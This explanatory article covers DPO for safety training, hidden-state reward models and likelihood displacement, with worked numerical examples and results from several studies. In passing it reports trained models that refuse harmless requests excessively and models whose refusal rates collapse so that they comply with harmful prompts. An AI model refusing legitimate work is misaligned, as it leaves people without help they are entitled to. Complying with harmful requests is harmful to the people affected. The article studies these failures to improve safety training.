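# Reward models built on a language model's hidden states, as a remedy for distribution shift in safety training with direct preference optimisation

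## Preference training, reward models and hidden states

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. In safety training, one of its many uses, the better answer declines a harmful request or handles it with care, and the worse one complies. The pairs stay fixed while the model changes, so after some training the answers may no longer resemble what the model would write. The usual remedy is to keep sampling new answers from the model and ranking them, which takes a great deal of computation. A hidden-state reward model is part of a proposal that requires less computation. It scores an answer for safety using the numbers that the language model computes internally while processing that answer, and training uses these scores to re-rank existing answers. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed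 this idea most fully in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*.

### Learning from ranked pairs

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is called a policy when treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

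Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers, and then moves on to ranked pairs of answers. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, and the rejected one suggests telling the professor that you were busy. Safety pairs have the same form. Each of the 83,400 entries in PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Deng and colleagues use, holds a question and two responses, and 28 human annotators labelled them with help from GPT-4. Such comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

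To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring the first answer to the second is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

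where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards split the annotators evenly. A lead of 1 gives the first answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. One way to arrive at the formula, which Zeng and colleagues set out, is to imagine that the annotator perceives each reward with a random error added. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), the formula follows exactly. The picture behind it is therefore of one true score per answer, with disagreement among annotators as noise. Only the difference between rewards counts, so adding the same amount to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing.

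A conventional reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It consists of a copy of the fine-tuned language model and an added linear layer that converts the copy's final hidden state into a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, so that the preferred answer $y_w$ scores above the rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model is a second large network that runs alongside the one being trained.

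The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this second network as a judge. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kinds of answer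 on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty was used in preference training before DPO, so concern about distribution shift predates DPO.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the sampling. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. Solving that relation for the reward gives

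$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. The remaining part, $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the implicit reward: an answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. Putting implicit rewards into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a pair,

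$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose the prompt asks how to get a fake ID. The preferred answer refuses and the rejected answer gives instructions. The reference policy assigns a log-probability of −40 to the refusal and −38 to the instructions, which makes the instructions about seven times more likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the implied chance that the refusal is better is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. After some training steps, the policy assigns −42 to the refusal and −50 to the instructions. The implicit rewards are now 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 for the refusal and 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2 for the instructions. The refusal's reward is 1.0 higher, so the implied chance rises to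 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

In this example, the DPO loss would keep falling if the gap widened further, and it would reach zero only if the implied chance reached 100%, so ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. The updates do shrink as the pair comes into order, with the weight on the pair falling from 0.5 to 0.27. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it has more than halved even though the refusal is now about seven times less likely than it was at the outset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that is still being revised, describes this as a common pattern in DPO, in which both probabilities drop but the rejected answer's drops further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss for this pair contains no term for them. Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well known, though it may be one reason why methods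 that sample as they train can do better.

### Where the answers come from

Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. In the original recipe, the developer samples two answers per prompt from the reference policy and has people rank them, so the pairs are on-policy for the first update and become increasingly off-policy as training changes the policy. Often the pairs are off-policy from the start, because reusing a public dataset is cheaper than collecting a new one. When a public dataset's source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers, which brings it closer to the data.

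Papers use the terms on-policy and off-policy slightly differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the current policy or a recent checkpoint, and it describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch before training and may mix it with older data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the term off-policy to answers that the model generated before training. The difference is only in terminology, but it affects how to describe the data that Deng and colleagues use, which is also a batch generated before training. Under the stricter usage, which is clearer for following a model through training, their answers become off-policy as soon as the weights change.

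The thorough alternative is online DPO, which repeats the cycle of sampling, ranking and updating. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the simplest version, which samples every new batch only from the current policy and updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. Sampling is slow because the model must generate each answer token by token, and every round needs a person or a reward model to judge the answers.

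Best-of-N sampling also needs a reward model, but does not train the policy. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring answers is a different method, called rejection sampling. Like any method that selects among existing answers, best-of-N can return a safe answer only if the policy generates one. If the policy answers a prompt safely once in a hundred tries, four samples will include a safe answer about 4% of the time, and even a perfect reward model cannot improve on that.

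### Hidden states and probes

Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the hidden states. The last layer's vectors determine the probabilities of the next token, and those from lower layers are intermediate results. A token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the final token's vector can reflect the complete answer. A conventional reward model usually computes its score from that vector for this reason, which Deng and colleagues also give for choosing the last token.

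A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results. To build one for safety, a researcher runs many safe and unsafe answers through the model, records the hidden states, and fits the weights so that safe answers score high. For example, if hidden states have two entries and the probe's weights are 1 and −0.5, a safe answer with hidden state (2, 1) scores 1.5 and an unsafe one with hidden state (−1, 3) scores −2.5. These scores can serve as rewards. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference of 4.0 into a 98% probability that the safe answer is better.

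A conventional reward model also ends in a linear layer, but training it normally changes the weights of the whole network below that layer, so it has to be a separate copy. A probe uses vectors that the language model already computes when it processes an answer, and training it doesn't change the language model's weights. The added part is tiny, even in Deng and colleagues' version, which has one classifier for each layer.

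Such a small component can only work if the hidden states already separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Earlier work on question answering, cited by Deng and colleagues, gives some reason to hope that they do. It found a significant gap between how accurately a model answers and how accurately a probe can read the truth from its hidden states. A model might likewise write harmful text even when its hidden states encode that the text is harmful. A reward model only needs this information to be readable, and to stay readable on new answers and after further training. It therefore matters less here that a successful probe does not establish that the model *uses* the information when it writes, a common objection to probing as a way of explaining models.

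### Three things called distribution shift

The phrase "distribution shift" covers at least three different troubles in this area, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

Policy-data mismatch is the gap between the answers in the training pairs and the answers the current policy would write. It can exist from the first step if the pairs come from another model, and it can grow as the policy learns. Online DPO addresses this mismatch by sampling new answers from the current policy, and Deng and colleagues' proposal mainly targets the same problem.

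Prompt shift occurs when a model faces prompts that differ from those it was trained on. Deng and colleagues train on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and test on three other collections, including Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a responsible model should refuse. A policy could match its training answers perfectly and still fail on a type of request that was absent from training. Sampling new answers to the training prompts would not help with this.

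Representation drift is the change in a model's hidden states for the same answer as DPO updates the model's weights. A probe fitted to the old hidden states may become inaccurate on the new ones. A frozen, separate reward model avoids this problem because its weights don't change. Reading the reward from the policy's hidden states therefore introduces a new problem while trying to remedy distribution shift.

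Deng and colleagues define distribution shift differently, as the policy's preferences departing from the true preferences. They attribute this to off-policy training having no reward signal for the policy's own outputs. The departure may well result from policy-data mismatch, but it is a different quantity. A policy can write answers much like those in its training pairs and still rank them wrongly, or it can rank every training pair correctly even after its own writing has changed. Evidence that a policy or a reward model ranks answers correctly therefore bears directly on Deng and colleagues' definition, but only indirectly on whether the training answers still resemble the policy's current output.

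### The proposal in outline

Deng and five co-authors at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen posted their paper as a preprint in March 2025 and revised it in June. It appeared that July in the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Vienna. The published version has a different title and reverses the first author's names, so the work may also be cited as Qiyuan, Bai and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*. The experiments use two sizes of Llama 2, an open model family Meta released in 2023, and one model from Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 family.

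The researchers first fit the reward model to the policy's hidden states on labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then sample several answers from the policy for each of a set of safety-related prompts, and use the reward model's scores to arrange these answers into preferred and rejected pairs. They sample answers only once. During training, they run each batch of pairs through the current policy, and the reward model scores both answers from the resulting hidden states. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the two scores into a preference confidence, the probability that the first answer is better. A variant of DPO called conservative DPO trains the policy towards that probability instead of towards certainty. If the scores have changed since the last pass, the pair's effective ranking changes too, which the researchers call re-ranking. They also update the reward model on every batch to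 keep pace with representation drift. The method depends on their hypothesis that DPO training changes how the policy ranks answers, while the set of answers it draws on stays roughly the same.

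## Checking whether distribution shift is what harms the model

A remedy for distribution shift is worth using only if shift is causing DPO's poor results, and several other faults can produce the same results. Suppose a developer trains a model with DPO on a public safety dataset and the model still complies with 40% of harmful requests. The answers in the preference pairs may be unlike anything the model would write, which is policy-data mismatch. But the labels may also be wrong, or may favour the less bad of two bad answers. The starting model may be too weak for any preference method to improve it much, or there may be too few pairs.

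The developer can test these explanations by changing one ingredient at a time. If mismatch is the cause, sampling answers from the current policy should help, even with the same prompts, number of pairs and labeller. If the labels are the problem, relabelling or removing doubtful pairs should help, even with the same answers. If the starting model is too weak, it should limit other training methods too. If there is too little data, the safety score should still rise as the developer adds pairs from the same source.

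A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which of these problems it treats. Several variants of DPO are meant to be robust to distribution shift, and *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sorts them by the kind of shift they model: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, or in the preferences themselves. The paper's own method covers all three but keeps the candidate answers fixed, so a gain from it would not show whether policy-data mismatch is harming the model. The paper lists rDPO as a variant aimed at noisy preference labels. Replacing ordinary DPO with rDPO is an easy way to test whether the labels are at fault.

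### One safety run, step by step

The experiment most often cited as evidence that mismatch does harm comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and trained it on SafeRLHF, which contains more than 30,000 expert comparisons from the same project as PKU-SafeRLHF. They preferred the more helpful answer when both answers in a pair were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models that played no part in training judged safety and helpfulness.

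| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-tuned model, no preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on newly sampled pairs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
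| DPO on newly sampled pairs, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| PPO from the Alpaca-tuned model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues credit the 16.4 points from the extra SFT to a smaller gap between the starting model and the preference data. That is plausible, but imitating safe answers also makes a model safer directly. Elsewhere in the paper, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model scores 52.1% before any preference training. This is probably the safety-tuned starting model, since the DPO result beside it came from that model, though the row isn't labelled as such. If so, 10.5 of the 16.4 points were there before DPO began. DPO then added 19.7 points, compared with 13.8 without the extra SFT, which leaves about 6 points that a better fit between the policy and the preference pairs could explain. The original mismatch may not have been large either. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports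 that the SafeRLHF answers came from models derived from Alpaca, which are closely related to the model that Xu and colleagues trained.

Filtering changes which pairs the model trains on but not the answers in them. It added 24 points, more than the SFT did. A pair of two unsafe answers teaches the model to favour an unsafe one, and removing such pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. The model learned to be helpful from the pairs of two safe answers, and removing those lowered its helpfulness by more than five points. When Xu and colleagues applied the same filter to PPO, the model often refused to answer. A safety rate of 95.8% can therefore partly reflect excessive refusals.

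In the rounds with new pairs, the safety-tuned model generated the answers and a learned reward model ranked them. The first round therefore changed the source of both the answers and the labels, and its 14.9-point lead over the unfiltered public pairs could come from either change. It also scored below the filtered public pairs. The second round is better evidence about shift, because a learned reward model still ranked the answers but a more recent policy generated them. Safety rose from 86.7% to 99.7%. However, extra training could also have contributed to this gain, as could the use of the latest model as the new reference policy in each round, which let the model move further from its starting point.

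PPO is the most useful control in the table. It reached 99.5% from the Alpaca-tuned model with unfiltered comparisons, and 99.6% from the safety-tuned one. So neither the starting model nor the labels nor the amount of data made a high safety rate impossible. Something in how DPO used those ingredients did, and the fixed answers are the obvious candidate. They are not the only one. PPO also learns an explicit model of preferences, which accounts for part of the advantage of online methods in general, and it applies its KL penalty to the policy's own answers. My guess would be that mismatch did some of the harm here and bad pairs did at least as much, but

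 the experiment cannot divide the blame more finely than that.

### Who wrote the answers

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the source of the answers in the preference pairs matters. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Then they ran DPO with pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying where the answers came from. They tested the resulting models on the first 100 harmful instructions in AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below are across the six models.

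| Source of the pairs | Mean attack success | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Pool of 6 similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o answer preferred, own answer rejected | 54% | 30–66% |
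| Larger model's answer preferred, own answer rejected | 55% | 33–69% |
| Dataset's preferred answer, own answer rejected | 57% | 31–69% |

The model's own answers gave the safest result, as the mismatch account predicts. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with that account. Its pairs keep the preferred answer from the original dataset but replace the rejected one with an answer the model wrote. This brings the data closer to the policy, yet attack success rises from 26% to 57%.

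Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when different writers supply the two answers, the model can lower its loss by learning to tell the writers apart. With GPT-4o's answers on the preferred side, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated preferred from rejected answers with hardly any overlap. When the model wrote both answers, they overlapped much more and the loss fell slowly. It is still unclear which features distinguish the writers. The attack success rate was 51% with the original mixed pairs, 49% after matching the lengths of the two answers, 60% after removing formatting, and 53% after matching their relevance to the prompt.

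The comparison that comes closest to isolating mismatch is between the model's own pairs (14%) and the original human-labelled pairs (26%), but here too the labeller changes along with the writer. The earlier fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF probably also drew the models towards the dataset's answers, so a model without it might show a wider gap. Some of the differences are too small to establish with 100 prompts. On Qwen2 7B, for example, own answers gave 27% and the 11-model pool 30%, each with a margin of about 9 points either way. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword score, which looks for stock refusal phrases, and on that score the 11-model pool does as well as or better than own answers on all six models. The GPT-4o score is more trustworthy because it is based on the whole response, but the ranking is still less certain than the averages suggest.

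*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, provides a better-controlled swap outside safety. It trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, and kept everything else the same. EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, whereas its own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B pairs are hard to dismiss as bad data, because they had improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. The result is the clearest sign in this group of studies that the match between the model that writes the pairs and the model trained on them matters in itself.

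Newer safety work mostly compares sources of data for SFT, not DPO. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason at length before answering. It told a frozen copy of the model that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, then fine-tuned the model on the responses that a safety classifier accepted. The SafeChain dataset has the same prompts, with answers from a larger teacher model. On the HarmBench test, training Qwen3 1.7B on the teacher's answers cut harmful responses from 52.7% to 47.3%, while training on its own answers cut them to 28.7%. On a second test, StrongReject, the teacher's answers raised the rate from 36.1% to 57.5%, and the model's own lowered it to 9.6%. However, only the self-written answers were generated with an instruction to refuse, so authorship isn't the only difference between the datasets.

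Lee and colleagues also give an identity that helps in thinking about mismatch. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the model's own answers to a prompt that the classifier accepts, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ be the model's own distribution restricted to those accepted answers. For any distribution $r$ over accepted answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}).$$

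The first term is the distance the model must move to become safe at all. If the model answers a prompt safely one time in ten, this term is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, whoever writes the training data. The second term is the extra distance that arises when the safe answers in the data are distributed differently from the model's own safe answers, and it is zero if the two distributions match. Only the second term is avoidable. Lee and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not by itself guarantee a better model.

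Sampling training data from the model once does not permanently remove distribution shift. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on its own earlier safe answers still differed substantially from the safety-prompted teacher it was meant to match. Deng and colleagues also sample once before training, so their model could have a similar gap.

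### When the preferred answer loses probability too

In the fake-ID example, the refusal became about seven times less likely while the DPO loss more than halved. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. Xu and colleagues illustrate the logic with three possible answers and a single pair that ranks the first above the second. The loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimise it while giving 10% to the first answer and 90% to the third, which no pair mentions.

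Whether displacement is harmful depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words that became more likely. This happens because DPO pushes the model along the difference between its internal vectors for the preferred and rejected answers. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

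For longer answers they measure the risk with a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the final-layer hidden states over the tokens of the preferred answer to get a vector $h^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $h^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2 .$$

With $h^+ = (2, 1)$, a similar rejected answer at $(3, 1)$ scores $7 - 5 = 2$, and a very different one at $(-1, 2)$ scores $0 - 5 = -5$. A higher score predicts more displacement. On two general preference datasets, ranking by CHES matched the amount of displacement, but ranking by edit distance or by the similarity of the last hidden states did not.

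The safety experiment used two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe SORRY-Bench prompt. A judge model labelled the answers as refusals or not, and a reward model broke ties. Razin and colleagues then ran DPO with refusal as the only goal. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like learning to prefer one of "No" and "Never" to the other.

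Initial policy-data mismatch can't explain this, because the models had written the pairs themselves. In the control, training on answers from a variety of other models, with human labels, caused no displacement and no loss of refusals, even though those pairs were further from the policy. The two answers in each pair were also more distinct than in the original data. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the damage. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers did too, though it raised refusals less than the filtering did.

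Displacement is therefore better treated as a separate fault that causes shift, because as the policy moves its probability elsewhere, its training answers become less typical of it. Re-ranking would not fix this, since swapping the order of two refusals still gives the model no complying answer to learn against. A preference confidence near 50% could limit the damage, because training would then do little to push the two answers apart. At a confidence of 55%, for instance, the target gap in implicit reward is only 0.2, whereas ordinary DPO sets no upper limit on the gap. But that depends on the reward model scoring two refusals as nearly equal. Fresh sampling has an advantage over a fixed pool here, because once the policy starts to comply, its new samples will include harmful answers that the judge can mark down.

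A fall in the preferred answers' probability is not always dangerous. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned models from eight families on Alpaca and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, much as Xu and colleagues had done with Llama 2. On Gemma 2, DPO sharply lowered the probability of the preferred answers. Yet across the models DPO was among the safest methods they tested, and the harm was that models refused innocent requests and gave poorer answers. With $\beta$ at 0.01, DPO damaged Llama 3.1 so badly that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. These results are also evidence that the Alpaca-then-DPO recipe does not always fail, though the models and tests differ from those Xu and colleagues used in 2024.

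### Checks to run before choosing a remedy

The cheapest check is how likely the training answers are under the current policy. Perplexity, which Zeng and colleagues define for whole sequences, adapts easily to an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big).$$

An answer of 40 tokens with a log-probability of −80 has a perplexity of 7.4, and one with −20 has a perplexity of 1.6. Perplexity adjusts for length, so long answers don't look unlikely just because they are long. The right comparison is with the policy's own *safe* answers to the same prompts, which the developer can collect by sampling and filtering, or by adding an instruction to refuse. Comparing the dataset's refusals with everything the policy writes would combine avoidable mismatch with mismatch that arises only because an unsafe model seldom refuses. Measuring preferred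 and rejected answers separately is also useful, because if one side is much less likely than the other, different writers may have supplied them, and the model may learn the difference in style instead of the difference in safety.

Next, the developer can record the log-probabilities of a fixed sample of preferred and rejected answers every few hundred steps, and have the policy answer the same prompts each time. If the preferred probability falls while compliance rises, this suggests harmful displacement, and the developer can look for the cause among pairs whose answers are nearly the same. If the preferred probability falls but the model stays safe, the developer can test for over-refusal next. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes two suitable collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, XSTest and OR-Bench. A loss that drops to almost nothing in the first few steps suggests that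 the pairs contain a shortcut.

Measuring ranking accuracy on held-out pairs cannot replace evaluating these generated answers. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) states formally that when the test answers follow a different distribution from the model's own answers, the measured risk can differ from the risk when the model is in use.

Neither likelihood check shows that mismatch *causes* the poor safety score. For that the developer needs a small trial, with the same starting model, prompts, number of pairs and training steps in each run:

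- the existing answers with their existing labels;
- the existing answers, relabelled by a reward model;
- fresh answers from the starting policy, labelled by the same reward model.

The difference between the first two runs is the effect of the labels, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the writer. Xu and colleagues' first round of new pairs and Wang and colleagues' main comparison both lack the middle run, so neither can separate the two effects. A further run with twice as many existing pairs would show whether there is too little data. The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences between runs. With safety rates near 60%, the gap between two runs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on 100 prompts and about 6 points on 500, not counting chance differences between training runs.

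A clear win for fresh answers would show only that mismatch at the start of training matters. To test whether mismatch that grows during training also matters, the developer can stop the third run halfway and continue it in two copies, one on the original batch and one on newly sampled pairs, with the same reward model ranking both. If the copies end up equally safe, one round of sampling was enough. If the resampled copy is clearly safer, sampling only once loses some safety, and adding a third copy that re-ranks the original batch would measure how much of that loss re-ranking recovers.

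## Replacing fresh samples with re-ranked ones

Deng and colleagues re-rank one batch of answers instead of sampling fresh ones because they hypothesise that DPO reorders the policy's most likely answers but leaves their overall distribution nearly the same. Fresh sampling would then mostly return answers the developer already has, and the developer would only need to learn which of them the policy should now favour. If the hypothesis is wrong, re-ranking sorts answers that the policy has stopped writing, and nobody scores the ones it writes instead.

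### The optimal policy

The argument starts from the penalised objective that DPO shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For one prompt, the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

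The denominator on the right is not a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

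Suppose a harmful prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Vague warning | 0.3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.6, 2.2 and 5.5. Dividing by their sum gives the fourth column, where the order is reversed. At β = 1.5 the multipliers are only 1, 1.9 and 3.8, and the instructions remain the most probable response.

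Deng and colleagues set β to 1.5 in their experiments. How strict that is depends on the scale of the rewards, because halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. They define the goal of safety training as a policy that makes one answer more likely than another only if it is safer, and in this example the exact optimum at 1.5 doesn't meet that goal. An answer that starts out less likely than another becomes more likely only if its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The refusal therefore overtakes the instructions only when $2/\beta > \log 6$, which means β below about 1.1.

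The example also shows that the two parts of the hypothesis can conflict. At β = 0.5 the order changes, but the distribution ends up 1.06 nats from the reference (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At β = 1.5 the distribution moves only 0.13 nats, but the order stays the same. Both parts can hold if the answers start out about equally likely. With reference probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 and the same rewards, the optimum at β = 1.5 is 0.16, 0.29 and 0.55, which completely reverses the order while moving the distribution only 0.14 nats. The hypothesis therefore suits a model that already gives safe and unsafe answers similar probabilities much better than one that strongly favours complying.

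### From the formula to a pool of old answers

The formula that Deng and colleagues offer as confirmation of their hypothesis is too general to confirm it. Any policy, even one that answers every prompt with gibberish, is exactly the reference reweighted by reward if each answer's reward is defined as $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula therefore holds however much the policy's content has changed.

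It does support the weaker claim that simulating a target policy from old samples is sound in principle. If a developer samples a pool of answers from the reference policy and then redraws from the pool, choosing each answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the distribution of redrawn answers approaches $\pi^*$ as the pool grows. Re-ranking is a rough version of this procedure, but it can fail when the pool is small. In the example, eight samples from the reference policy include no refusal 43% of the time. Reweighting such a pool cannot produce a refusal, which the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives two times in three.

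DPO also doesn't carry out the redrawing. Its loss ignores answers outside the pairs, as in Xu and colleagues' three-answer case, so $\pi^*$ is only one of many policies that minimise the loss, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If the pairs in the example contain just the instructions and the warning, training at β = 0.5 fixes only the ratio of their probabilities, at 1 to 3.7. Probabilities of 0.20 for the instructions, 0.74 for the warning and 0.06 for a refusal minimise the loss as well as the table's 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, but make a refusal one-eleventh as likely.

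*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes a related proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs broader dataset coverage than online methods do, because it can't otherwise keep the policy near the reference. The paper also notes that online methods do better even on tasks where staying near the reference isn't particularly useful, so keeping the policy near the reference can't be their only advantage.

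### Whether training changes the order

Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested the first part of the hypothesis directly, though not on safety data alone, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and tracked whether each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. In the Pythia run they present in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the probability gap in pairs the model already ordered correctly.

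They explain this with a threshold on the loss. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one by $c$ in log-probability, training reverses their order only once the loss on that pair falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. In the fake-ID example, the instructions were more likely by 2, so with β at 0.1 the loss has to fall from 0.69 to about 0.60, which is easy. If the gap were 50, which can happen when two answers differ in length, the loss would have to fall below 0.007.

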